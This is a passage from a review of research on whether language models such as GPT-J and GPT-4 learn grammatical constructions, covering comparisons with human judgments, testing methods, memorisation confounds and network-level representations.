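The claim that these findings "refute the hypothesis" that GPT-J uses rules here goes too far. For "-ive", the analogy learner's lead over the best rule learner was not statistically reliable, and even for "-ous", the analogy learner disagreed with GPT-J about 30% of the time. A model could also have a rule and still remember common words that the rule would produce. The results are evidence against the theory that speakers, or models, never store regular forms.

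GPT-J's choices also differed from people's. When 22 English speakers chose endings for the same adjectives, the learner that matched them best used analogy but counted each word once, however often it occurred. This fits the usage-based view that productivity depends on how many different words appear in a slot. For adjectives in "-ive", this learner agreed with the majority of people 76% of the time, compared with 63% for GPT-J and 44% for the larger GPT-4. For adjectives in "-ous", the figures were 64%, 50% and 40%.

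With 50 adjectives of each type, GPT-4's scores are not clearly different from guessing, and newer models may do better. But there is other evidence of the same difference. People rate a rare word like "precancellation" as fairly familiar because they recognize its parts, while GPT-J gives such words no advantage. Pierrehumbert, one of Hofmann's co-authors, suggests in Ravindran (2025), *Q&As with Janet B. Pierrehumbert*, that models need so much text probably in part because they lack a humanlike mental vocabulary. However, Misra and Mahowald's models learned "a beautiful five days" better from examples with more varied words, so models may use variety in some patterns and not in others.

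### Probabilities and direct questions

The way researchers test a model's grammar can reverse their conclusion. In 2023, Vittoria Dentella and colleagues asked language models whether sentences were grammatical, scored the answers against fixed labels, and reported poor performance. The next year, Jennifer Hu and colleagues compared the probabilities the models assigned to sentences with the human judgments from the same study, and found a strong positive correlation. The models had learned much of what affected people's judgments, although their answers didn't show it.

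Some direct questions about grammar would puzzle people too. Futrell and Mahowald discuss one that asks a model to pretend that "glart" can mean both a group of aliens and the action of pleasing, and decide whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. They weren't sure how to answer, since the instructions don't specify whether "glart" can be a verb that takes an object. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the expected answer, with an explanation that the answer depended on this kind of detail. Futrell and Mahowald add that a model may use a different mechanism to answer questions about grammar than to write ordinary sentences.

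Probabilities require choices as well. "She gave the book to the boy" has one more word than "She gave the boy the book", so Yao and colleagues divided each sentence's log probability by its length before comparing them. This can change the result, as in this invented example:

| | Words | Total surprisal | Surprisal per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gave the boy the book | 6 | 24.0 bits | 4.0 bits |
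| She gave the book to the boy | 7 | 26.6 bits | 3.8 bits |

The total favors the double object version, while the average favors the one with "to". Researchers should therefore report whether their conclusion depends on which measure they use. Direct questions are still useful for finding out what a model can explain about language, and they are the only option when a company doesn't release the probabilities.

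### Examples that a model can't have memorized

In 2023 Goldberg asked GPT-4 what "she sneezed the foam off the cappuccino" means, and it gave a detailed and correct explanation. She thought its training text was unlikely to contain an explanation of the sentence, since readers don't need one. But linguists have been explaining sentences like this in print since at least 1995, so it is an especially poor test of whether a model can interpret something new.

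Invented words avoid this problem, but only if researchers can check that the words are new to the model. Hofmann and colleagues chose GPT-J partly because its training text is public, and they couldn't do the same check for GPT-4. Models may also handle unfamiliar strings unreliably, so Li and colleagues instead put familiar words in unlikely combinations, such as "She traded her the epicenter". A model that fails with invented words but succeeds with sentences like this may know the construction and have trouble only with the new words.

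A test should also require the model to apply the grammatical distinctions it can identify. GPT-5.4 sorted invented adjectives like "asneld" into the right class almost perfectly but didn't apply the restriction that goes with that class. A study with only the sorting task would have overestimated the model's grammatical ability.

### Which people should a model resemble?

People give a range of ratings even to sentences that linguistics textbooks present as clearly good or bad. Tom Juzek showed this in 2024 for sentences from CoLA, a widely used test built from such examples. A model that gives one of these sentences a middling score may match people's judgments and still lose points on the test.

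People's judgments of grammar also differ. Ewa Dąbrowska reported in 2010 that ordinary people's judgments depended more on the particular words than linguists' judgments did when the sentences had fillers far from their gaps. A model that is sensitive to the words in such sentences might therefore match most speakers but not the experts who wrote the test. In Hofmann and colleagues' study, the mismatch could be in the opposite direction, because the 22 volunteers were highly educated and much of GPT-J's training text came from the web, including informal discussions.

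Researchers need ratings from many people for the same sentences they give the model. The slider ratings of the dative pairs, for example, show which sentences people prefer and by how much. A fair comparison would also measure how well one group of people predicts another group's ratings, since a model shouldn't be expected to match people's ratings more closely than people match each other's.

### Is a construction a unit inside the network?

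None of these experiments has isolated a part of a network that represents the double object construction or the caused-motion construction. Li and colleagues, like Rakshit and Goldberg, measured where sentences lie in relation to one another. Such measurements may describe a model's behavior without identifying what produces it. The interventions on fillers and gaps did change predictions, but they altered a property that several constructions share. Wang and colleagues interpret their results from the artificial language with the structures BAA and ABA as showing that a learned structure becomes a unit for further learning. Their networks certainly used the difference between the two structures, but they could have done so without storing either one as a separate unit.

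Rakshit and Goldberg say they are looking for the circuits that handle verbs' preferences between the two dative constructions. A similar experiment on caused motion could copy a value from "She pushed the foam off the cappuccino" into a sentence with a nonsense verb, and test whether the model then infers that the foam moved. If the same value worked with many verbs and didn't affect unrelated sentences, it would be reasonable to call the construction a unit in that network.

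A negative result would be harder to interpret. Goldberg doesn't think constructions exist separately from their remembered examples, so she wouldn't expect to find a separate unit in a brain either. Futrell and Mahowald call linguistic structures "Real Patterns", a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He thought a pattern was real if it let people predict something more efficiently than a full description would. In that sense, constructions can be real without being separate parts of a network. But rules can be real in that sense too, so researchers would have to compare how well rules and constructions predict which new sentences a model or a person accepts.
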